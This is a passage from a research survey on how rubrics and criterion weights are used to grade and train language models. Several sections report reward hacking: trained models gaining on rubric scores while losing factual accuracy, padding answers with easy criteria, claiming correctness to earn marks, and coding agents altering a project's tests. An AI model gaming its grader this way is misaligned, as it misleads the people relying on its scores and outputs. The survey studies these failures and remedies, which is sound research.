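These weights can also differ between two answers to the same prompt, so a criterion that both answers meet may not cancel out. This means the scheme is not a linear rule in the usual sense.

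The training gains were much larger than the gains in accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model won 76.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, after training on the full method's scores, and 61.9% after training with equal weights. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether equal weights helped less or did harm.

### Why a weight of 3 may not count three times as much

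A weight multiplies the difference between two answers' scores on a criterion, so its effect depends on how much those scores vary. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with graders that score each criterion on a continuous scale, based on the probability of "yes" relative to "no". If answers that meet criterion k score Δₖ higher on it, on average, than answers that don't, meeting it raises the weighted total by an average of wₖΔₖ, where wₖ is the criterion's weight.

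For the small grader Mistral-7B, this gap averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. Suppose a criterion with weight 3 has a gap one standard deviation below the average, and a criterion with weight 1 has a gap one standard deviation above. The first then counts only 1.2 times as much as the second. Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem, because the gap shrinks when the grader makes mistakes. If the grader gets 30% of verdicts wrong in each direction instead of 10%, the weight has half the effect.

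Rescaling every criterion to the same gap made rankings worse for continuous scores, even when Fan and colleagues calculated the gaps from the right answers. In the worst case, the share of groups of answers ranked entirely correctly fell from 37% to 22%. The unequal gaps were partly useful because they gave more influence to criteria on which the grader could clearly separate the answers. Dividing by a small gap also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores.

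Fan and colleagues then compared equal weights with a benchmark's official weights (3 for "hard" criteria and 1 for "soft" ones) and with weights from a small neural network trained on labelled rankings. The network's inputs are the grader's scores and each criterion's type, so it can weight criteria that weren't in its training data. The table gives the percentage of groups ranked entirely correctly with two graders and five ways of converting the scores.

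| Scores | Mistral: equal | Official | Learned | Qwen: equal | Official | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.8 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 81.6 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| Yes or no | 30.7 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 56.8 | 58.5 | 62.0 |
| Probability | 74.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 81.4 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Rank-based | 70.6 | 70.3 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| Clipped | 80.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 82.9 |

Official weights lowered accuracy in four of the ten settings and made no difference in two. Learned weights raised it in nine. The four losses were small, at two to five groups each out of roughly 520. Even small losses are surprising, because the correct ranking in this test used the official weights, so they would have scored 100% with perfect verdicts. A weight can therefore reflect a criterion's importance correctly and still be the wrong number to multiply an imperfect grader's scores by.

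The "clipped" scores cap extreme values at limits estimated from each group of answers, so no single criterion can dominate the total. With equal weights, clipping raised Mistral's accuracy by 4.4 points but lowered Qwen's by 0.6. Clipping made a bigger difference in training. With equal weights and 31 or 32 criteria per prompt, writing models trained on clipped scores averaged 52.2 out of 100 over three runs, compared with 45.8 for raw scores and 43.3 before training.

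### When estimated weights overtake the plain mean

In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) works out how much data is needed for estimated weights to beat equal ones. The weights apply to AI graders on a panel, not criteria in a rubric, and are estimated from the graders' ratings alone, without human labels. The method jointly estimates each item's quality and how sharply each grader's ratings rise with quality. It gives more weight to graders whose ratings separate good items from bad ones.

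The plain mean loses a fixed amount of accuracy, Δ, by ignoring differences between graders. Estimated weights lose about κ/N, where N is the number of items and κ measures how hard the weights are to estimate. The two losses are equal at N = κ/Δ, and with more items than that, estimated weights are more accurate. In a simplified model, Δ is roughly proportional to the square of the variation in the graders' reliability, so halving the variation quadruples the number of items needed for estimated weights to match the plain mean. If all graders are equally reliable, estimated weights are always less accurate than the plain mean.

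In simulations with five graders whose reliability varied a good deal (a standard deviation of at least 26% of the average), the estimated weights were more accurate than the mean at least 93% of the time with only 25 items. Dawes's rule of thumb would require 75 to 100 cases for five cues. One likely reason is that Ahn's model assumes every grader's ratings rise with quality, so no weight can have the wrong sign. The same restriction helped Parpart and colleagues' half-ridge model on small samples.

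The sample-size effect from the judgment literature is clearer with Dawid–Skene, a standard and less restricted method of combining annotators' ratings. It estimates 20 numbers per grader on a five-point scale, compared with five in Ahn's model. On three benchmarks with human ratings, Dawid–Skene did worse than the plain mean with 50 items and better with the full sets of 360 to 19,725 items. Ahn's model beat the mean at both sizes, by .005 to .027 in rank correlation with the human ratings.

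Applying such weights to criteria carries an extra risk. The model estimates each grader's reliability from its agreement with the other graders, which makes sense if they all rate the same quality. But a safety criterion may have little in common with criteria for clarity and detail, so it would get a low weight however important it is.

Forecasting offers a comparison case with labels, because events eventually show which answer was right. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts from pairs of language models, learning two weights from about 500 or more resolved questions. The weighted forecast matched or beat the best single model in the group for 28.1% of pairs, compared with 6.2% for the simple mean. With so many questions per weight, there was little risk of overfitting. However, the weights did not have to add up to 1, so they could also correct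 forecasts that were too high overall.

Fitting weights to labels can also emphasize the wrong criteria. *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) predicted how many "helpful" votes software reviews received. Regression put 79% of the weight on length and gave expertise and specificity negative weights. Another method weighted each criterion by how well it separated the most and least popular reviews. It put 47% on length and ranked reviews better, but regression had the higher linear correlation with the votes. Regression may simply have learned what attracts votes, which is a poor guide for anyone who wants to reward expertise.

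### How flat is the maximum for rubrics?

With the criteria and verdicts held fixed, good weights usually gain one to four points over equal ones. Yang and colleagues come closest to plotting accuracy against the weights. Accuracy rose as α increased from 1 (equal weights) to 2, then stayed about level at higher values.

Ties could explain that shape. Two answers that meet the same number of criteria tie under equal weights, and the benchmarks gave half credit for a tie. If each answer has an 80% chance of meeting each of ten unrelated criteria, about 20% of pairs tie despite meeting different criteria. Unequal weights can break these ties, and if they favor the better answer 60% of the time, accuracy rises by two points with no other decisions changed. Hogarth and Karelaia's mixed rule, which counts the criteria each answer meets and breaks ties by the most important one, might then provide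 much of the benefit without numerical weights.

Weighting helps more when one criterion is essential. Both methods helped most on the precise-instruction benchmark, where pairwise weights added 4.2 points and uncertainty weighting added 13.4. Checking whether the answer follows the instruction is probably enough to settle many of the comparisons there. The grader still has to get that check right, and with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini as grader, pairwise weights added only 0.8 points on this benchmark.

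Choosing the right criteria matters far more than weighting them. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o was 42.9% accurate with criteria written from the prompt alone and 70.0% accurate with Shen and colleagues' refined criteria, before any weighting. In Pan and colleagues' tests on RubricBench, replacing human-checked criteria with model-written ones lowered one grader's accuracy from 79.1% to 53.8%, and adding weights recovered only 1.3 points of the loss.

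Moderate weights are also a poor way to mark a criterion as indispensable, since two "important" items on the scale of Gunjal and colleagues outweigh an "essential" one. If nothing can make up for a wrong diagnosis, the grader can check the diagnosis first and fail the answer outright if it is wrong.

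## What happens to a short list of criteria when a model is trained on it?

In the judgment studies, the cues a judge uses don't change the objects being judged. For example, judging a German city's size by whether it has a football team doesn't affect which cities have one. But when a language model learns from a reward labeler, training makes the features of its higher-scoring answers more common, whether or not those features make an answer better. Answers also change when a developer applies a rubric to a different model, but in training the rubric itself causes the change, so a criterion can lose its validity because the developer used it.

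### Ten units of effort

Suppose a model can spread ten units of effort over five qualities of an answer, and each quality adds the square root of its effort to the answer's true value. With two units on each, every quality adds √2, or about 1.41, and the true value is 7.07. The reward labeler scores only two of the qualities, so its score is 2.83.

The score is highest when all ten units go to the two graded qualities. It rises 58%, to 2 × √5, or 4.47. The other three qualities then add nothing, so the true value falls 37%, also to 4.47. The table shows how both values change as effort moves to the graded qualities, with the rest spread evenly over the ungraded ones.

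| Effort on each graded quality | Effort on each ungraded quality | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 7.07 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 3.46 | 6.93 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 4.00 | 6.45 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The first step loses only 2% of the true value, and the last one loses nearly a third. Mild training on an incomplete rubric can therefore be almost harmless even when full optimisation is harmful.

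Testing the rubric before training might not reveal the problem. If the untrained model always spreads its effort evenly, so that its answers differ only in total effort, the two graded qualities rank every pair of its answers correctly, even though they misrank every pair among the four answers in the table.

### When leaving something out becomes costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a general version of this problem, in which a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but resources are limited. One example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. It has the same form as the effort example, because utility is the sum of the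 attributes and the limit applies to the sum of their squares.

Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. In the effort example the minimum is zero, which is why the loss stops at 4.47.

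The loss can be made as large as one likes under four conditions:

1. Pushing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.
3. The objective never changes.
4. The machine optimises the objective completely.

This is because the first condition guarantees that, for any level of utility, however low, some state has the highest score among those that reach that level. From that state, the machine can still raise the score by sacrificing more of the omitted attribute. Any state with a higher score has utility below that level, so complete optimisation has to end below it too.

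For written answers, the second condition depends on whether doing poorly on an ungraded quality can make an answer harmful or only less useful. Omitting a drug's dose makes an answer less useful, but giving a dangerous dose makes it worse than no answer.

Utility can rise at first, then level off and fall, as it does in the recommender example whichever pair of attributes the objective includes. The effort example lacks the early rise only because it started from the best possible allocation.

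The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied the same difficulty in pay. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, teachers may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. For a teacher who does some of both kinds of teaching, and leaving out an adjustment for risk, the best rate of pay for tested skills is

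B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ is the benefit of a little more tested teaching, and B₂ is the benefit of a little more untested teaching. C₂₂ measures how quickly the teacher's cost of adding untested teaching rises as the amount grows, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one kind raises the cost of adding work on the other. If both benefits equal 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, because the two kinds of teaching compete for time, the best rate of pay for test scores is 0.5. If the ratio is 1, the school should pay nothing for test scores. If the ratio is −0.5, because teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, the best rate is 1.5.

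A short rubric is therefore safer when improving the graded qualities makes the ungraded ones easier to improve. A model that gets better at finding the right diagnosis may also explain the risks better, even if nobody grades the explanation.

The outcome is different when the qualities are complements, so that one is worth little without the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a building contractor whose punctuality the customer can measure but whose care the customer can't. If the job is worthless without care, and time spent on one task is time lost to the other, the best contract pays a fixed wage, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all the effort away from care. Likewise, if an answer's true value were the product of its five qualities instead of their sum, fully optimising two of them would reduce that value to zero.

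A school can weaken the incentive by paying less per point. Halving every rubric score doesn't weaken it in GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the rubric studies below, because GRPO divides the differences between answers' scores by their spread. The developer instead has to stop training early or add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Length as a single cue

In early systems trained on human preferences, the length of an answer accounted for much of the reward. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with reward models, which are graders that learn to predict people's preferences. To isolate the effect of length, they compared answers of similar length before and after training. In this comparison, 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, a set of long-form questions, 27% on a set of conversations, and 53%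 on technical questions.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the version trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons against the untrained model, and the version trained with the full reward model won 58%. On the other two datasets, the length-only version's win rate was one percentage point higher than that of the full-reward version.

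Rewarding length alone therefore achieved nearly as much as using the reward models. This doesn't make length a good measure of quality, because AI annotators picked the winners and may have favoured long answers themselves. Length also doesn't fully explain the gains. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the model before this training won only 48% of comparisons, although those answers were longer than the ones from the length-trained model.

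Reward models' bias towards long answers has since become weaker and less uniform. In *PIKA* (2025), a dataset project that used a recent reward model, length correlated with reward at .31, and the longest of five answers scored highest on 31% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. An older one was still biased towards long answers, but several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

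*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows that length can predict an answer's quality without contributing to it. Within a question, longer answers scored higher with all six graders, with median rank correlations of .60 to .74, because answers that covered more of the rubric were longer. The relationship disappeared between writers, where answers of about 230 characters averaged .875 and answers of about 520 characters averaged .868. Length was a proxy for completeness, and a model can write longer answers without making them more complete.

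Penalising length can create other problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with length penalties of increasing strength. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's wording became more confident and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

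They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably detect such a shift. The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction, test answers and true quality, but a different model at the start of training. All test scores are identical, yet one case is a clean success, one succeeds with a side effect, one moves the bias to another feature, and one overcorrects and lowers quality. Even a developer who knew the true quality of every test answer couldn't tell the cases apart. The developer could do so by examining the trained models' own answers and measuring the features that might have changed. High held-out accuracy on old answers is therefore weak evidence that a short rubric will be a safe reward.

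### Models that gain on the rubric and lose elsewhere

Longer rubrics have the same problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with about 26 criteria per prompt. Three leading models then compared its answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

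This result came from a run with an accurate reward labeler, so mistaken verdicts were not the main cause. Mahmoud and colleagues point to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight went to criteria for content that should be present, and under 9% to criteria for errors or unwanted content. A writer can list the facts an answer should contain far more easily than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%.

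A second problem is that a weak labeler can mark criteria as met when stronger judges would reject them. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the labeler had just begun to mark as met and measured the share that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the labeler, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training, while with a stronger labeler it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was to accept an answer that did only one of the two things a criterion required.

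*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise pushes training in no consistent direction, so it tends to average out over many answers. Bias favours the same features every time, so training makes those features more common.

### Why thirty criteria can fail like three

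*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the clearest explanation of how models exploit a long list of criteria. Its medical rubrics came from RubricHub, where medical prompts average about 30 criteria each. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the weighted sum of the criteria raised its score on detailed medical criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria for whether an answer made the right decision for the patient. In a retrained set of runs, most of that drop came within the first 50 steps.

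In a weighted sum, an easy criterion adds as much to the score as a hard one with the same weight. Recognizing that a patient needs emergency care takes medical reasoning, while reminding the patient to drink water takes almost none. If each is worth one-thirtieth of the score, a model that gets the first wrong can make up the loss with the second.

The researchers saw this incentive before any training, when they edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

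Combining the same criteria differently improved the physicians' score. It rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss, when a group of criteria counted only if the answer met all of them. Having the labeler read the whole list and give a single score raised the physicians' score to 36.7. Making answers 42% shorter left it at 27.1, so length alone did not explain the loss. A penalty for moving away from the starting model restored the score only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

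None of the reward-trained models returned to the untrained model's 54.1. That score somewhat overstates the untrained model's quality, because its cautious answers missed most of the detailed requirements. The pattern also varied by subject, with a comparable measure falling by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but rising by 16 in writing, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Judgments without a rubric aren't a reliable standard either, since in science one judge preferred the untrained model in 90% of comparisons and another in 1%.

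Training can also make a rubric less able to distinguish between answers. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers received full marks on 41% of prompts after 600 training steps, so the rubric could no longer rank them. Some of the marks went to answers that merely claimed to be correct.

### Changing the criteria at every step

*Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, tests a simple way to make a rubric harder to exploit. At each training step, the method removes a random share f of the criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The labeler still checks the whole rubric in one request, so the method doesn't reduce the work of grading.

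On average, randomly removing criteria changes only the scale of each answer's advantage over the others, which GRPO ignores. Removal also adds noise, mostly to advantages that rest on few criteria. Suppose each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being removed. If an answer leads by one criterion, the random variation in its lead is as large as the average lead. If it leads by nine equally weighted criteria, the variation is only a third of the average. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gives a less reliable signal than a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition, and their experiments don't establish it as the cause.

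Dropping criteria independently works poorly when they repeat one another. One rubric about an elbow injury in children has three criteria on the upper age limit, including one that requires a section with that title. If r criteria always get the same verdict and each is dropped with probability f, their shared signal disappears only when all r are dropped together, which has probability fʳ. With three such criteria and f at 50%, this happens in 12.5% of steps, and in the other 87.5% at least one criterion still rewards the same behaviour. *Block* dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, which raises the probability of dropping all three to about 50%.

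The researchers trained Qwen models of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the labeler. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, graded their answers to new prompts using separate rubrics. The table gives Claude's scores, averaged over training steps 400 to 600.

| Subject and model size | No dropout | 30% | 50% | Blocks minus independent, both at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | +0.8 |
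| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | +2.8 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | +1.9 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | +1.5 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | +1.8 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | +2.2 |

The direction of the results is fairly consistent, but almost every figure comes from a single training run. The exception, the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, gives reason for caution. A second run with 50% independent dropout scored 23.1, which eliminates the three-point gain over no dropout. The +2.8 for blocks is measured against that second run. In the first pair of runs, blocks scored 1.1 points lower than independent dropout.

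Dropout also slows the decline without stopping it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model without dropout peaked at 67.5 and lost 21.5 points by step 600. With 50% dropout, it peaked at 69.8 and lost 16.4. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a much better model than continuing to step 600 with dropout. Finding that peak requires occasional checks by a better grader, which in this study cost about 20 times as much per token as the labeler.

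In medicine, training with 60% of the criteria removed scored half a point lower than training without dropout, possibly because the remaining criteria covered too little. Giving more weight to the criteria that currently separated the answers best did even worse, at 27.0 against 28.2. Better weights improved training in the comparisons described earlier, but weights based on the latest verdicts may reinforce whatever the model has begun to exploit.

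### More criteria or changing criteria?

In the effort example, fully optimising for k graded qualities gives a true value of √(10k), which is 3.16 for one quality, 4.47 for two, 5.48 for three, 6.32 for four and 7.07 for all five. Each added criterion helps only because it covers a quality the rubric had left out. A second criterion for a quality already on the list would leave the ungraded qualities at zero. Thirty criteria that are mostly about whether an answer mentions something may resemble two graded qualities more than five.

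A short list of criteria can achieve the same coverage if the criteria change during training. Suppose the labeler scores two of the five qualities at a time and picks a new pair at random at every step. Over many steps, each quality counts two-fifths of the time, so the average score is two-fifths of the true value. That average is highest when the model spreads its effort evenly, which brings the true value back to 7.07. This works only if the model can't detect which pair is in use and learns slowly compared with how often the pair changes. If the labeler draws its pairs from only four of the qualities, the fifth still falls to zero. Rubric dropout samples from a fixed rubric, so it also can't add a check that the rubric lacks.

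In theory, choosing the criteria is better than drawing them at random. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete objective can keep improving outcomes if the person regularly replaces it with the attributes that currently offer the most benefit for the resources they need. The steps must be small, and the machine must not waste resources. In the effort example, once all the effort has gone to two qualities, switching the criteria to the three neglected ones raises the true value. It rises from 4.47 to 6.45 after one unit of effort has shifted away from each of the original two.

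The experiments do not show which remedy is better, because none of them trained otherwise identical models on a short and a long rubric and compared the results with independent judgments. They do show that adding up scores on about 30 criteria is not enough protection. Grouping criteria that must all be met makes it harder to offset a serious failure with easy points, and new criteria for faults can cover what presence checks miss. The length penalty that produced overconfidence suggests that correcting one fault can lead to another, so someone has to keep reading the trained model's answers to decide which criteria to add next.

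## How can one find the number of criteria a particular grader needs?

Published experiments can't settle how many criteria a given grader needs, but a developer can measure it with a few hundred pairs of answers and people's opinions on which answer in each pair is better:

1. Draw pairs at random from the kind of answers the grader will judge. Both answers in a pair should respond to the same prompt. Ask people which is better.
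2. Split the pairs into a selection half and a test half, keeping all the pairs from one prompt together.
3. Have the grader check every criterion on every answer. On the selection half, calculate each criterion's validity and discrimination rate.
4. Count the pairs in which one answer dominates the other. Sensible rules can disagree only on the remaining pairs.
5. On the selection half, find the criterion that predicts best alone, then keep adding whichever remaining criterion raises accuracy most. After each addition, plot accuracy on the test half.
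6. Stop when the next gain is within its sampling error.
7. Repeat when the graded models change.

Developers commonly compare AI graders with experts on a convenience sample instead of a random one, and seldom justify its size, according to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026). *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) says that any tuning of the grader, such as rewording its instructions, should use data other than the human-labelled sample. Because the developer also uses the test half to decide where to stop, an unbiased figure for the final rubric requires a third set of pairs.

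The procedure works for criteria that apply to many prompts. With criteria written for a single prompt, the developer has to pool similar ones first.

### Eight invented criteria

All the numbers in this example are invented. A grader compares medical answers on eight yes-or-no criteria. Errors on the criteria are independent, except that "lists warning signs" and "says when to see a doctor" always get the same verdict. The linear rule is a ridge regression, which minimizes the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights.

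Each row adds one criterion to those above it. The last three columns give the percentage of new pairs that each rule would get right if the developer had enough data to know the true order and weights.

| Criterion added | Discrimination rate | Validity | Take-the-best | Tallying | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likely diagnosis | .40 | .80 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Says when to see a doctor | .50 | .70 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
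| Explains the risks of treatment | .40 | .70 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Gives self-care advice | .40 | .65 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 72.1 |
| Avoids jargon | .50 | .60 | 72.0 | 70.8 | 73.0 |
| Contains no dangerous instruction | .02 | 1.00 | 72.6 | 71.2 | 73.1 |
| Lists warning signs | .50 | .70 | 72.6 | 70.7 | 73.1 |
| Uses headings | .50 | .50 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 73.1 |

With all eight criteria, one answer dominates in 42% of pairs, and the two answers get identical verdicts in another 3%. Choosing the dominant answer when there is one and guessing otherwise scores 62%.

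Tallying gets worse after the sixth criterion because it counts the duplicate in full and also counts headings, which add only noise. The linear rule splits one weight between the duplicate and the criterion it repeats, and gives headings a weight of zero.

The gains would be less certain on a real test set. To find the error in a gain, the developer scores each pair 1 for a right choice, ½ for a tie and 0 for a wrong choice, then calculates how much each pair's score changes when the new criterion is added. The standard error is the standard deviation of those changes divided by the square root of the number of pairs. With 300 test pairs, the third criterion improves take-the-best by 2.4 points with a standard error of 1.0. The fourth adds 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.8, so the developer would stop at three.

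A test of 300 pairs can justify three criteria, though adding more would raise accuracy by about two points in total. The fourth criterion's gain reaches 1.96 standard errors only at about 590 test pairs, and the fifth's at about 1,770. Testing the two together requires only about 460 pairs, given their joint gain of 1.6 points. A developer may reasonably keep an extra criterion without this proof if it takes little effort to check and clearly points in the right direction.

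### What the sample size permits

A validity v estimated from n differing pairs has a standard error of √(v(1 − v)/n). With 100 differing pairs, an estimated validity of .70 has a standard error of .046, so the true value could easily be .62 or .78.

Comparing two criteria is even harder. If their true validities are .70 and .75, and the developer estimates each from 100 separate pairs, the estimates will rank them in the wrong order about 21% of the time. The .05 gap equals 1.96 standard errors when each criterion has about 610 differing pairs. With that many, a new sample would show a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors only half the time, and raising the chance to 80% takes about 1,250 differing pairs per criterion. If a criterion has a discrimination rate of .40, it takes about 1,500 labelled pairs to get 610 differing ones.

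The exact order of similar criteria is therefore often guesswork. In the simulations by Katsikopoulos and colleagues, take-the-best started with the truly most valid cue 17% of the time after learning from two objects, compared with 13% by chance, and 56% of the time after learning from ten.

Learning a criterion's direction takes far fewer labels than learning its rank. A validity of .70 is 1.96 standard errors above .50 with about 20 pairs that differ on the criterion. With a few hundred labels, a developer can drop criteria that point the wrong way and sort the rest into a few rough levels of importance, but can't rank 12 similar criteria.

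### Rare failures and vetoes

The check for dangerous instructions adds only 0.1 points to the linear rule's accuracy, so a developer who followed the stopping rule would drop it. The two answers differ on this check in only one pair in 50, and average accuracy gives preferring an answer that recommends a fatal dose the same weight as preferring one with more jargon.

Adding the criterion to the sum doesn't solve the problem either. Ridge regression gives it a small weight because it rarely differs between the two answers. When one answer contains a dangerous instruction, the six-criterion linear rule picks that answer 19% of the time and tallying picks it 11% of the time. Take-the-best never does, because it checks this criterion first. If choosing a dangerous answer is as bad as 50 ordinary mistakes, using the criterion to veto dangerous answers, whatever their other merits, would halve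 the total harm from the five-criterion linear rule's mistakes.

Several recent graders use vetoes of different strengths. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, gives zero if any mandatory criterion fails and at least 0.40 otherwise. The stated reason is that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well written it is. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also gives zero if two essential criteria are only partly met. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the answer that satisfies more hard rules always scores higher, and softer principles only rank answers that satisfy the same number of them.

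A softer veto limits the score. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tests coding agents, gives zero if an agent breaks certain conditions, such as by changing the project's own tests, but only caps the score, for example at 0.60, if the agent fails one of its "blockers". Partial credit helped to compare four of the models, which earned full credit on just 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, too few to tell them apart. The medical training method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies its vetoes to parts of the rubric. An answer that delays urgent care, for instance, loses the credit for one part but can still make up for the loss in other parts.

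Vetoes also magnify a grader's mistakes. If a rubric has five vetoes and the grader wrongly applies each one to 5% of good answers, independently of the others, 23% of good answers score zero. A rubric should therefore have few vetoes, and only on criteria the grader judges accurately.

Random pairs contain too few dangerous answers to measure that accuracy. At a discrimination rate of .02, finding 100 pairs that differ means labelling about 5,000. It is easier to insert dangerous instructions into ordinary answers and count how many the grader misses. If it misses none of 300, its true miss rate on such cases is probably below 1%.

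### Fast-and-frugal trees

A *fast-and-frugal tree* extends the idea of a veto to a series of checks on a single case. Any check can end the process with a decision, and the last check always does. In *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011) define it as a tree with m cues and m + 1 exits, one for each cue except the last, which has two.

One of their examples is a decision tree that helps emergency doctors decide where to send patients with severe chest pain. If the heart trace shows a certain change, the patient goes to the coronary care unit. If not, and chest pain isn't the main complaint, the patient goes to a regular bed. Otherwise the patient goes to the unit if any of five other warning signs is present. This tree predicted better than a logistic regression that used eight cues.

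The exits determine which kind of error the tree makes. Suppose a grader runs three checks for unsafe answers. Each flags 80% of unsafe answers and 20% of safe ones, with independent errors. The third check decides any case the first two leave undecided. The table shows what happens to 100 unsafe and 900 safe answers, again with invented numbers.

| Exit at check 1 | Exit at check 2 | Unsafe answers accepted | Safe answers rejected |
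|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if flagged | Reject if flagged | 1 | 439 |
| Reject if flagged | Accept if not flagged | 7 | 209 |
| Accept if not flagged | Reject if flagged | 23 | 65 |
| Accept if not flagged | Accept if not flagged | 49 | 7 |

Moving from the second row to the first makes sense only if accepting one unsafe answer is worse than rejecting 36 safe ones.

Luan and colleagues proved that the first exit on which two trees differ determines which tree rejects more. If one tree rejects every answer flagged at that check and the other accepts every unflagged one, the second tree can reject only flagged answers, all of which the first has already rejected. The first tree therefore rejects at least as many answers, both safe and unsafe, whatever the later exits are.

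In the simulations with three cues, trees separated the two kinds of case about as well as a majority vote, but used an average of 1.75 cues, compared with 2.36 for the vote. An ideal method given every property of the cues did better and always used all three. When it had to learn those properties, it did worse than the trees until it had about 200 cases to learn from. Trees built from five cues separated the cases barely better than trees built from the best three, but the extra cues allowed finer control over the balance of errors.

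### Agreement among graders cannot replace human labels

Collecting people's opinions is the slowest part of the procedure, but it is risky to skip it and treat the majority verdict of several AI graders as the right answer. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows why. In that study, five AI graders and three people scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlations between pairs of scorers.

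| Quality scored | Two AI graders | Two people | An AI grader and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | .36 | .36 | .21 |
| Hallucinations | .35 | .36 | .24 |
| Task quality | .53 | .47 | .42 |

On the first two qualities, which are subjective, the graders agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. Most of that gap disappeared for task quality, which has constraints that a scorer can verify. The researchers extrapolated that on the two subjective qualities, even averaging an unlimited number of similar graders would match people's scores less well than one more person would. For task quality, two graders were enough.

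Graders can also agree more with each other without agreeing more with people, as Han and Kim found when they clarified the criteria that graders disputed. On news summaries, rewriting the same number of other criteria barely changed agreement among graders, so the increase came from choosing the disputed ones. But on all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed criteria than after rewriting the others, though chance could explain each difference. A rewrite can lead every grader to interpret an ambiguous criterion the same way, even if people meant something else by it. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria and a small set of human labels to decide what those criteria should mean.

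One of their checks shows that graders can agree on an obvious mistake. A criterion was supposed to fail any answer that asked follow-up questions, but two graders passed an answer made up entirely of them, even though one of the graders had correctly explained why it should fail.

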